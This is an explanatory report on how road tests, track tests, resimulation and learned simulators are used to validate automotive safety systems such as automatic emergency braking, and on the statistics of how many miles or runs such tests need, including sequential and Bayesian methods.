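# Road Tests and Simulation for Automotive Safety Systems: Sample Size, Cost and Learned Simulators

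## The systems under test and the ways of testing them

Automotive safety systems use a car's sensors to warn the driver, brake in an emergency, keep a distance from the car ahead or, in the most automated cars, do all of the driving. Carmakers must show that these systems are safe, and regulators, insurers and consumer organisations run their own tests. Testing is hard because serious failures are rare. A driver can own a car for years without its emergency braking activating, either correctly or by mistake, so a month of trouble-free driving is weak evidence that the system is safe.

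Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so manufacturers have traditionally tested safety systems by driving very long distances. This is slow and expensive, so engineers also stage dangerous situations on test tracks, replay old recordings through new software and build simulators, including a newer kind fitted to recorded driving rather than written by hand. How much road testing these methods can replace depends on the system and on what the test has to establish.

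### Emergency braking and its relatives

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a good running example because it does one thing and nearly every new car has it. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), legally defines AEB as a system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users in or near the car's path and automatically applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. The rule behind that definition, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes AEB as various sensors and sub-systems that work together. Typically a camera, often with a radar, detects an object ahead. Software estimates the distance to the object and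 the closing speed, then divides distance by speed to get the time to collision. If that time is short and the object is in the car's path, the software predicts a collision, and a decision step then warns, brakes or waits.

It is hard to decide how long AEB should wait before braking. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to what a dry road allows, needs 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h. To avoid a stationary car, AEB must therefore start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would hit. From 40 km/h, 0.7 seconds is enough. The earlier AEB brakes, the more often it does so when the driver would still have steered away or the obstacle would have turned out to be nothing.

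Honda, Nissan, Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch and several trade associations argued that the new US standard's higher test speeds would cause more mistaken braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). The main trade association expected new rear-end collisions as a result. These companies have an interest in a softer rule, but the arithmetic supports the direction of the effect, though its size remains uncertain. NHTSA asked for data on this in November 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, while proposing to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

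Forward collision warning alerts the driver with sound and light before any automatic braking, and leaves the response to the driver. Adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead at a gap the driver has chosen, controlling the engine and brakes continuously, not just in an emergency. Its braking is limited, so the driver has to step in when the car needs to brake harder. All of these systems count as driver assistance because a human stays responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions.

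The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, Level 2 combines steering and speed control under the driver's supervision, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and warnings fall outside the scale because AEB intervenes only for a moment and a warning only informs the driver.

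### What a test may ask

One test of AEB is whether it brakes when it should. The rare event is a miss, meaning a failure to brake when needed, and the sample is counted in test runs. Imminent collisions are so uncommon in ordinary traffic that engineers stage them. Under the eCFR standard, the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, moving at 20 km/h or braking, and a mannequin that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. The car must not touch either. With a stationary vehicle ahead, it must avoid contact from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and up to 100 km/h if the driver does.

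Older requirements were much milder. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit AEB to nearly all their US cars. They completed the pledge this year, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. A system satisfied the pledge if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. So cars sold with AEB can differ widely in what their systems can do. In preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, NHTSA found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, which suggests that misses are not especially rare in those conditions.

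AEB also has to be tested for false activations, where it brakes when it shouldn't. These are rare, and they are counted per mile or hour of ordinary driving because nobody can list in advance everything that might mislead the sensors. The eCFR standard tests for them in only two situations. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks trenches and, in a separate run, between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. It fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Both runs take place in daylight, on a dry surface, with no bridge or sign overhead, although overhead metal is a familiar source of false radar alarms. A pass therefore rules out two known errors but doesn't measure how many false activations occur per mile.

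Even a perfect count of misses and false activations would not show whether the system lowers harm overall. Most false activations hurt nobody, because harm requires a vehicle close behind, a driver in it who cannot react in time, and a hard enough impact. For example, Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the US regulator ended a four-year investigation on the ground that the braking had shown little hazard to drivers. People also adapt to the system. The *FESTA Handbook* (2021), a guide to studies of this kind maintained by the European support projects FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE, mentions that a benefit might fade because drivers who count on the warning may drive on until it comes.

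For overall harm, the rare event is a crash or an injury, and the natural unit is the driver, observed with and without the system. A thousand miles driven by one person provide less information than a hundred miles driven by each of ten people, because one person's driving varies less. The handbook therefore advises that adding drivers helps more than lengthening the study.

A benchmark rate can link false activations to harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction in the car. In that example, AEB may brake falsely no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This limit is strict because few false activations end in a collision, but it is also lenient because the benchmark includes rear-end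 collisions that AEB cannot prevent.

### From traffic to simulation

The test methods differ in how much of the real situation they keep.

| Method | Real | Staged, replayed or modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Field operational test | Car, sensors, driver, traffic | Nothing |
| Test track | Car, sensors, road surface | Other road users, sometimes the driver's reactions |
| Resimulation | Software under test, recorded sensor data | The car's response; traffic only repeats the recording |
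| Hand-built simulator | Software under test | Car, sensors, surroundings and traffic, all from engineers' equations and rules |
| Learned simulator | Software under test | The same parts, with some or all of the models fitted to recorded driving |

"Field operational test" (FOT) has two easily confused meanings. FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE use it to mean a study with ordinary drivers. For example, a hundred people might drive equipped cars on their daily routines for a few months to two years, usually with no experimenter on board and with recorders that run automatically. During a baseline period, the system collects data but gives the driver no signals. The researchers then switch it on and compare the two periods. The comparison covers the system and the driver together, so it includes drivers who ignore the warnings or turn the system off.

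Engineers at carmakers and suppliers often use the same term for a long validation drive before release, as do Betschinske and colleagues. In such a drive, the car covers a set distance on routes that represent its later use, and the engineers count hazardous behaviour such as false activations. If the count stays within the limit, the system passes. The drive has no baseline period, and the driver need not be a typical customer. It can show how often AEB brakes unnecessarily, but not whether ordinary people crash less with AEB than without it. Engineers can't infer the mileage needed for one purpose from the mileage that suffices for the other.

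Innamaa, Louw and colleagues (2020) point out in *Applying the FESTA methodology to automated driving pilots* that a study with ordinary drivers also needs a function mature enough for them to use in real traffic without supervision. Prototype automated driving systems are not that mature, so L3Pilot, a European project with 13 carmakers, ran "pilots", which kept the automated functions to predetermined routes and used specially trained safety drivers where prototypes drove in open traffic. Because safety drivers are there to keep the drive safe, their behaviour is a poor guide to how customers would behave.

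Track tests use a staged hazard and, in some runs, a staged driver response. In the eCFR standard's manual braking tests, a controller presses the pedal 1 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning and aims for a deceleration of 0.4 g. Real drivers vary far more. The rules also keep stray objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path and forbid testing in rain or fog. Betschinske and colleagues regard this simplified environment as the method's main drawback. Its strength is that engineers can stage rare events with a real car and real sensors.

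Resimulation feeds sensor data from earlier drives to new software. Betschinske and colleagues report that manufacturers do this routinely to avoid repeating the whole validation drive after every software change. Old recordings cannot be reused directly when the hardware changes, because a different sensor, or the same sensor in a different place, would have recorded different data. The only remedy the researchers found was a tool, described in a 2021 press release, that converts old recordings into the data new sensors would have produced, but no technical details are public.

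Resimulation also cannot show the effect of new braking, because if the new software brakes where the old software did not, the car in the recording still keeps its old speed. This hardly matters for counting false activations, since the count depends only on when the software decides to brake, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether the braking would have prevented a crash.

Closed-loop simulation removes that limit, because the surroundings respond to what the tested car does. In a hand-built simulator, engineers can make a pedestrian step out from behind a van ten thousand times, with small variations and no risk to anyone. But they also have to model the pedestrian, the van, the low sun and the radar echo. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, environments and vehicles too crude for simulation to replace road testing completely, and warn that small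 inaccuracies can grow into large errors in the result.

A learned simulator derives some or all of these parts from data, which can range from a few logged trajectories to very large driving records. Its traffic may behave more like real traffic, at least in situations that resemble the recordings. But recordings contain few crashes and near-crashes because these are rare on the road. Both kinds of simulator have a simulation gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what happens on the road. Measuring this gap requires real runs.

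### Rates, counts, confidence and power

Suppose a household wants a smoke alarm that burnt toast sets off less than once a year. "Once a year" is an event rate, which is the number of events divided by exposure. Exposure is time for the smoke alarm and would be miles driven for AEB. The count varies from year to year even if the rate stays the same. A smoke alarm with a true rate of one false alarm a year will give none in 37 per cent of years, one in another 37 per cent and more than one in the rest. These numbers follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur one at a time, independently, at a steady average rate.

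One silent year is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is acceptable, because an unacceptable alarm can stay silent that long more than a third of the time. The confidence level is one minus the largest chance that an unacceptable alarm passes the test. A test of one silent year has a confidence level of 63 per cent. If the household requires three silent years, an unacceptable alarm passes at most 5 per cent of the time, and the confidence level rises to 95 per cent.

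The longer test also fails more good alarms. An alarm that goes off falsely every ten years on average has a 74 per cent chance of passing, which is the test's statistical power for such an alarm. One that goes off falsely every three years has a false alarm rate a third of the household's limit, but is still more likely to fail than pass. To pass more good alarms at the same confidence level, the household would have to test for even longer and allow one or two false alarms.

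A 95 per cent confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects bad alarms. It does not mean that an alarm which passed has a 95 per cent probability of being good, a misreading that Betschinske and colleagues also warn against. They also rule out extending the trial. If the alarm sounds in the third year and the household adds more time, a bad alarm gets another chance to pass by luck, and the real confidence level falls below the stated one.

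The Poisson assumptions of independent events and a constant rate may not hold on the road. A car that brakes falsely under one bridge will do so every morning on the same commute, so ten events can have a single cause. The rate may also differ between rain and sunshine, and a software update can change it suddenly.

Studies with ordinary drivers apply the same ideas to a difference between groups. FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE assume a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that does not exist and a power of 80 per cent. Under these assumptions, a study with two groups of 400 drivers can detect a small effect, one-fifth of the normal spread between drivers, while groups of 75 are enough for an effect of half the spread. These group sizes suit quantities that researchers can measure for every driver, such as speed or following distance. Comparing crash rates requires far more drivers, because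 most will not crash during the study.

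## How many miles or test runs a road test needs

A road test works like the trial of the smoke alarm, with miles in place of years. A carmaker decides what rate of harmful events it can accept, uses the Poisson distribution to calculate in advance how far to drive, and passes the system if no harmful event happens over that distance.

### The event-free distance

Let A be the accepted rate in events per mile and d the length of the test in miles. A system whose true rate is exactly A has, on average, A × d events during the test. Under the Poisson distribution, its chance of having none is e^(−A × d), where e is about 2.718. A system with a higher rate has a smaller chance, so no unacceptable system passes more often than that. The carmaker wants to hold this chance down to α, which is one minus the confidence level. Setting e^(−A × d) equal to α and solving for d gives the event-free distance:

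d = −ln(α) / A

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 1/A is the average distance between events at the accepted rate. The formula gives the number of these intervals the car must cover without an event. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and the car must cover 3.0 intervals, just as the household needed three silent years. At 99 per cent it must cover 4.6 intervals, and at 67 per cent only 1.1.

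The 67 per cent figure comes from the worked example in ISO 21448, which does not require a particular confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues write that going from 67 to 99 per cent makes the test 4.6 times as long, but the formula gives a factor of about 4.2 (4.6 divided by 1.1). Their factor would be right if the shorter test were exactly one interval long, which corresponds to 63 per cent confidence. The low confidence level in the standard's example matters more than this error, because it lets a system exactly at the acceptable limit pass one time in three.

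### False activations of emergency braking

Engineers turn the rear-end benchmark in ISO 21448 into an accepted interval by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. The standard suggests a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the interval longer and the test harder. Engineers can lengthen the interval further with a safety factor. A separate factor corrects for collisions that happened because the driver in front braked for a good reason.

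The US had 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles driven in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios* (2018) reports that rear-end collisions made up 32.4 per cent of US crashes in 2014. If that share still held in 2024, there were about 2 million rear-end collisions that year, or one per 1.6 million miles. Without any safety factor, a car with AEB would then have to be driven 1.8 million miles without a false activation for 67 per cent confidence, 4.9 million for 95 per cent and 7.6 million for 99 per cent.

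These distances are large but possible for a big manufacturer, and longer than some validation drives. In *Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks*, a 2019 paper written largely at the truck maker Daimler, Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer and colleagues give 2 million kilometres as the distance used to validate current driver assistance, and add that no law prescribes one. Against the US rear-end benchmark, 2 million event-free kilometres (1.2 million miles) would give a confidence level of 53 per cent.

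The count also depends on which activations reviewers judge to be false. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, explain that this is hard to judge from a road recording because it contains only one version of events, so someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise. In a simulation, engineers can run the same scene with and without the braking and see whether a collision follows. For road recordings, Betschinske and Peters propose supporting human reviewers with an automatic classification to make their judgements more consistent. In an event-free test, the label given to a single borderline activation can decide whether the system passes.

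Some published results cannot be compared with a benchmark of this kind because they don't give a rate per kilometre. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AEB system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that learned when to brake from driving data. Over more than a billion kilometres in customers' cars, the system had over 100 correct activations for every false one. A system that activates often could have that ratio and still brake falsely more often than the limit allows.

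### Why good systems fail the event-free test

An event-free test is the shortest that gives a chosen confidence level, but it has less statistical power than a longer test that allows some events. Suppose AEB's true rate of false activations is half the accepted rate. Over three accepted intervals it averages 1.5 false activations, so it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. A system with a tenth of the accepted rate has a 74 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance, AEB needs a rate of about one twenty-eighth of the accepted rate.

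If the test allows k events, engineers choose a longer distance so that a system whose true event rate equals the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of k or fewer events. The table shows the results, calculated from the Poisson distribution. The mileage column uses a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate for 2013.

| Events allowed | Accepted intervals to drive | Miles for the death rate | Passes if twice as safe | Passes if ten times as safe |
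|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 46% | 99% |

Even if the test allows three events, a system that is twice as safe as the benchmark has less than a 50 per cent chance of passing. The test reaches the usual 80 per cent power only if it allows 12 events and runs for 19 intervals, which is about 1.8 billion miles for deaths or 32 million for false activations at the US rear-end benchmark. Engineers must fix the number of allowed events in advance. Sequential tests let them check the data repeatedly, but under stricter rules.

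Developers should therefore aim far below the limit. A failed test is also weak evidence against a system. An AEB system that records one false activation in 4.9 million miles may still be better than the benchmark, even though the engineers have not proved it.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

The same arithmetic requires far more miles when the event is a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage needed to test a fully automated car. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Human drivers would have caused an average of 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the fleet was almost certain to have no deaths whether or not its cars were safe. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, has since driven far more miles.

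Kalra and Paddock first considered a car that never fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Their formula treats each mile as a separate trial instead of using the Poisson distribution, but for events this rare both methods give the same answer.

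No real car is perfect, so they also asked how far the fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. The relative random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so 95 per cent confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. If the fleet's true rate equals the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars.

A carmaker will usually want to claim that its automated car is safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Suppose the car has 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the automated cars 43. A count of 43 is just low enough to establish the difference with 95 per cent confidence. But the actual count will be above 43 about as often as below it, so the power is only 50 per cent. Raising the power to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles and about 500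 years. If the true improvement is only 5 per cent, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

These last figures use a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the test is expected to produce more than 30 events. The approximation slightly underestimates the miles needed even for the 20 per cent improvement, where an exact Poisson calculation gives about 13 billion. For a car twice as safe as a human driver, their formula would give 1.1 billion miles, with about six expected deaths. That is too few for the approximation to be reliable, and the exact calculation gives the 1.8 billion miles found above.

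Human drivers' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes per 100 million miles have changed little since the RAND study. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths. The agency's overview for 2024 gives 74 injuries, and its crash count works out to 188 over the same distance. The table repeats the RAND calculations with these rates.

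| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-free distance, RAND | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Event-free distance, latest rates | 272 million | 4.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, RAND | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate to within 20%, latest rates | 8.7 billion | 130 million | 51 million |
| 20% improvement at 80% power, RAND | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
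| 20% improvement at 80% power, latest rates | 11 billion | 167 million | 66 million |

The US death rate rose sharply between the two near-identical figures, reaching 1.38 in 2021, and then fell again. At the 2021 rate, the event-free distance would have been 217 million miles. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02. If that rate held all year, the distance would be 294 million miles, but in recent years the rate has been higher in the second half.

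Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. For deaths, this holds at any reasonable confidence level. Even at 50 per cent, which they say the industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, the cars would have to drive 64 million miles without a death. The conclusion is less clear for crashes, because a large test fleet could drive 65 million miles, though it might take years.

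The required distance also depends on what regulators want to establish. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, in which the car must be at most slightly worse than human drivers. Suppose regulators tolerated a death rate up to 10 per cent above the human rate, and the car's true rate was 20 per cent below the human rate. By the RAND formula, the distance needed for 80 per cent power would fall from 11 billion to 5 billion miles. No test fleet could drive that far either, and regulators would have to defend the tolerance in public.

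Trucks require similarly long tests. Elgharbawy and colleagues calculate a requirement of about 220 million event-free kilometres from German heavy truck traffic in 2015, which had 787 deaths in 58.9 billion kilometres. The customary 2 million kilometres would show only, with 50 per cent confidence, that a fully automated truck is no more than about 26 times as deadly as a human-driven one. They consider the shorter distance adequate for today's driver assistance because a driver can override it, but that reason no longer applies once the driver stops supervising.

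### Repeated test runs

Each run on a test track succeeds or fails, so the relevant quantity is the probability of success, here called reliability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that choosing between a rate per mile and a probability per trial also determines which statistical model applies and what data engineers must collect.

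If a system succeeds with probability p in each independent run, it completes n runs without failure with probability p^n. To show a reliability of at least p, engineers need enough runs to bring p^n down to α:

n = ln(α) / ln(p), rounded up

At 95 per cent confidence, 59 runs without failure show a reliability of at least 95 per cent, and 299 show at least 99 per cent. At the same confidence level, one clean run shows only that AEB avoids the collision at least 5 per cent of the time, and five clean runs show at least 55 per cent. A regulation can use a handful of runs as a minimum requirement, but passing them is weak evidence of reliability.

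Even AEB that avoids 99 per cent of collisions, above the 95 per cent target, has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

Comparing two systems takes more runs than testing one against a fixed target because both results contain random error. Suppose one version of AEB succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and another in 95 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none, and 80 per cent power, the usual formula gives

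n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05²

This comes to about 430 runs for each version. Telling 98 per cent from 99 per cent takes about 2,300 runs each. An engineer who runs each version 20 times and picks the one with fewer failures is therefore choosing mostly by chance.

The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of runs relevant to it, which can be far smaller than the total. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a large campaign in which a vehicle ahead brakes. The braking method missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, so the miss rate is known precisely. But braking was unnecessary in only 18 trials, and the system braked in four of them. The measured false activation rate is therefore 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 48 per cent. The paper calls this a thin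 sample. In a second campaign, with traffic crossing the road, braking was unnecessary in 71,497 trials, and the false activation rate was 1.1 per cent.

Fifty-nine runs at one speed, with one dummy in good light, also measure reliability only under those conditions. To cover night, rain and oncoming headlights as well, engineers have to either draw the runs from a mix of conditions that matches real use or do 59 runs in each condition.

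### The assumptions behind the mileage

The calculations so far assume that events are independent, that the test miles resemble later use and that the benchmark is known exactly. None of these assumptions is quite true on the road. Zhao and colleagues still consider such models a useful approximation, but some departures from the assumptions can make a test almost worthless.

False activations at the same bridge are not independent. Suppose each test car that meets such a bridge passes it repeatedly, so that false activations come in groups of five on average. The test then has only a fifth as many independent chances to detect an unacceptable system. For the same confidence level, the cars must drive five times as far without a false activation, about 25 million miles instead of 4.9 million at the US rear-end benchmark. Engineers can reduce the problem by varying the routes, or by counting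 each bridge once if they define the accepted rate in the same way.

A single crash can also injure several people. In 2024, 2.42 million people were injured in 1.68 million injury crashes in the United States. If the engineers count injury crashes instead of injured people, the event-free distance rises from 4.0 to about 5.9 million miles. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths raises the distance by only about 8 per cent, because most fatal crashes kill one person.

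The formula still works when the rate varies, for example because AEB brakes falsely more often in low sun than under cloud, as long as the test contains the same share of low sun as later use. If the shares differ, the formula can give the wrong confidence level. Suppose all false activations happen on one kind of road, and the test routes contain half as much of it as customers' routes do. A test planned for 95 per cent confidence then gives only 78 per cent. If the test routes contain none of it, even the worst system passes, however many miles it is driven.

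For this reason, Elgharbawy and colleagues give variety of weather, light, roads and traffic more weight in practice than total distance. Variety alone can also mislead, because a route with many difficult bridges will overstate how often customers encounter faults. Zhao and colleagues describe representative road miles as random sampling from real operation. Faults turn up in such a sample roughly as often as customers would encounter them, which is an advantage over a list of situations that engineers consider dangerous.

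The benchmark also depends on place. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. An automated car would have to drive 188 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than New Mexico's, and 637 million miles to show the same for Rhode Island. A car tested in one state and judged against the national average may look safe only because the roads there are safer.

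Under-reporting adds uncertainty. NHTSA's figure of 6.18 million crashes for 2024 covers only those the police recorded. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, includes unreported crashes and estimates 13.1 million. It also counts 4.9 million injuries that needed medical attention, against NHTSA's 2.4 million. With the higher crash figure, the event-free distance for crashes falls from 1.6 million miles to about 750,000. The direction of the error depends on what the test counts. If a company logs every scrape of its automated cars and compares the total with police reports for human drivers, its cars will look worse than they are.

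Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, so they say their mileages are best cases. They note that one year's figure is only an estimate, and that the safety of human driving changes during the test. Accounting for this uncertainty requires even more miles.

### What an update does to miles already driven

All of these distances must be driven with one version of the system, because miles driven before a software change are evidence about the old version. Elgharbawy and colleagues warn that each software upgrade may invalidate the road evidence collected so far. In the procedure that Betschinske and colleagues derive from ISO 21448, a failed test may also require engineers to modify the system, and testing then starts again from zero.

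This can make a long test impossible to finish. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives 1.8 million miles a month, so it would need nearly three months to complete an event-free test of AEB at 95 per cent confidence. If a company with that fleet changed its braking software every two months, it would never finish the test on the road.

Resimulation partly solves this problem for false activations. If the sensors are unchanged and the replay reproduces what the software would have done in the car, the old miles can be used to test the new version. This is a strong reason to keep the raw sensor data and not only a list of activations.

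But the engineers must not have used the same recordings to develop the update. Suppose a drive produces two false activations, the engineers correct both, and a replay of the whole drive then shows none. That replay does not count as an event-free test, because the engineers made the update to remove those two events. Elgharbawy and colleagues describe a related effect from software testing, the pesticide paradox: a test repeated unchanged eventually stops finding errors. A fair check needs new miles, or recordings set aside before work on the update began.

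It can be reasonable to keep counting miles driven before a small update if engineers can show that the update affects only a function that plays no part in braking. This is much harder to defend when a camera network has been retrained, because correcting one kind of mistake may introduce another. Bayesian methods can give the earlier miles partial weight, but someone must first justify how much.

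Resimulation cannot make old miles usable for estimating a new version's crash and death rates, and pooling the miles of all versions can hide a serious deterioration. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death when an update makes it ten times as deadly as human drivers. On average, the first death comes about 9 million miles later. The pooled rate is then one death in 284 million miles, about a third of the human rate.

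## Statistical methods that need fewer road miles

An event-free test measures only whether a harmful event happened during a long drive. The recordings contain much more, including every time the car came close to one, and engineers usually know something about the system before the drive begins. Several statistical methods use this extra information to shorten the test, but each relies on assumptions that the event-free test does not need.

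### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Extending a test after the car brakes falsely raises the chance that a system exactly at the limit will pass. Suppose engineers plan a test of 3.0 accepted intervals with no events allowed. If the car fails, they extend the test to 4.7 intervals with one event allowed, then to 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. A system exactly at the limit would pass any one of these tests 5 per cent of the time, but it passes about 11 per cent of the time when engineers try all four in turn.

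The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets engineers check the results after every mile and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Engineers choose two event rates: the accepted limit and a lower rate that a good system should have. As the car drives, they calculate how many times more probable the record so far is at the lower rate than at the limit. This ratio grows with every mile without an event and drops with every event. The car keeps driving until the ratio rises above an upper bound, in which case the system passes, or drops below a lower one, in which case it fails. Wald's bounds already allow for the repeated checking.

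Let r be the lower rate divided by the limit, and β the allowed chance of failing a system that has the lower rate. After k events, the system passes once it has driven this many accepted intervals:

[ln((1 − β) / α) + k × ln(1 / r)] / (1 − r)

With 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power to pass a system twice as good as the limit, the test requires 5.5 intervals without a false activation, plus 1.4 intervals for each one that occurs. Three false activations within the first interval would end the test in failure. If the system is twice as good as the limit, the test takes about 13 intervals on average, compared with 19 for the fixed test with the same planned power. At the US rear-end benchmark, that is about 22 million miles instead of 32 million. For a system exactly at the limit, the test ends after about 8 intervals on average. A single test can run far longer than the average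 because the method sets no maximum length.

Wald's method does not reduce the minimum test distance. In this example, a system with no events must drive 5.5 intervals to pass, compared with 3.0 in the event-free test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99 per cent confidence, Wald's formula gives a minimum below the event-free distance only if engineers accept a chance of more than about 92 per cent that a good system will fail. Even then, the shorter test would not provide 99 per cent confidence, because a system exactly at the limit has more than a 1 per cent chance of covering any distance shorter than the event-free distance without an event.

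The required distance also depends heavily on the choice of the lower rate. If engineers set it only 10 per cent below the limit, a system must drive about 28 intervals to pass, even without an event. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal for driver assistance that instead compared the limit with a higher rate. This shortens the drive, but the test then checks whether a system is barely acceptable or worse, and it no longer limits how often unacceptable systems pass.

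### Starting from what engineers already believe

Bayesian inference assigns a probability distribution to the unknown event rate. The distribution before the test is the prior, and updating it with the test results gives the posterior. Engineers can then state a probability that the system is good enough, which a confidence level does not give them, although that probability depends on the prior.

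For Poisson events, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. If the car has k events in d miles, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + d, so b works like miles already driven. Suppose engineers choose a = 1 and set b to two accepted intervals. They then need only one more event-free interval, instead of three, for a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit.

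Engineers who want to claim no prior knowledge can set a = 1 and b = 0. This flat prior treats all rates as equally likely and again requires 3.0 event-free intervals. Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula in ISO 21448 to a Bayesian derivation. Jeffreys' prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, is also common and cuts the requirement to 1.9 intervals, which shortens the test at the US rear-end benchmark from 4.9 million to 3.2 million miles.

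The test is shorter only because Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on rates near zero. A system exactly at the limit would pass the shorter test 15 per cent of the time. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until the industry has an accepted way of choosing another. The flat prior isn't neutral either, because a prior that is flat for events per mile is not flat for miles per event. Jeffreys' prior avoids this problem. But a regulator who wants to limit how often bad systems pass has good reason to reject the shorter test.

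Early stopping can still cause errors with Bayesian methods. With the flat prior, the probability of meeting the limit reaches 95 per cent after 3.0, 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8 intervals for zero, one, two and three events respectively. Engineers who stop as soon as it reaches 95 per cent therefore pass the same 11 per cent of systems at the limit. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports simulations of a related problem, in which stopping early biased the posterior when the true effect had a fixed size.

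Early stopping is easier to justify in a study that measures something than in one that passes or fails a product. An example is a track study of how quickly people brake after a warning, where participants and track time are limited. Yang (2025), in *Improving pre-crash safety systems*, developed predictive Bayesian optional stopping for such studies. Researchers stop when they reach a statistical target set in advance, or when the results so far suggest they probably won't reach it with the money or track time available. In Yang's simulations, ordinary Bayesian stopping was more efficient than fixing the number of participants beforehand, and the predictive version did better still when the study had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching its target. Stopping because the target seems unlikely to be reached saves resources but leaves the study's question unanswered.

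### Assuming the worst about the prior

Few engineers can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no events, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as being 90 per cent sure that the car meets a certain design goal. The method then searches all priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result.

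When the test produces no deaths, the worst prior is simple. It puts all the favourable probability on a car that only just meets the goal, and all the rest on a car just worse than the accepted rate. Let q be the prior confidence that the car meets the goal g, and C the probability the engineers want to reach for the accepted rate A. The distance without a death is then

d = ln[(C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − q) / q)] / (A − g)

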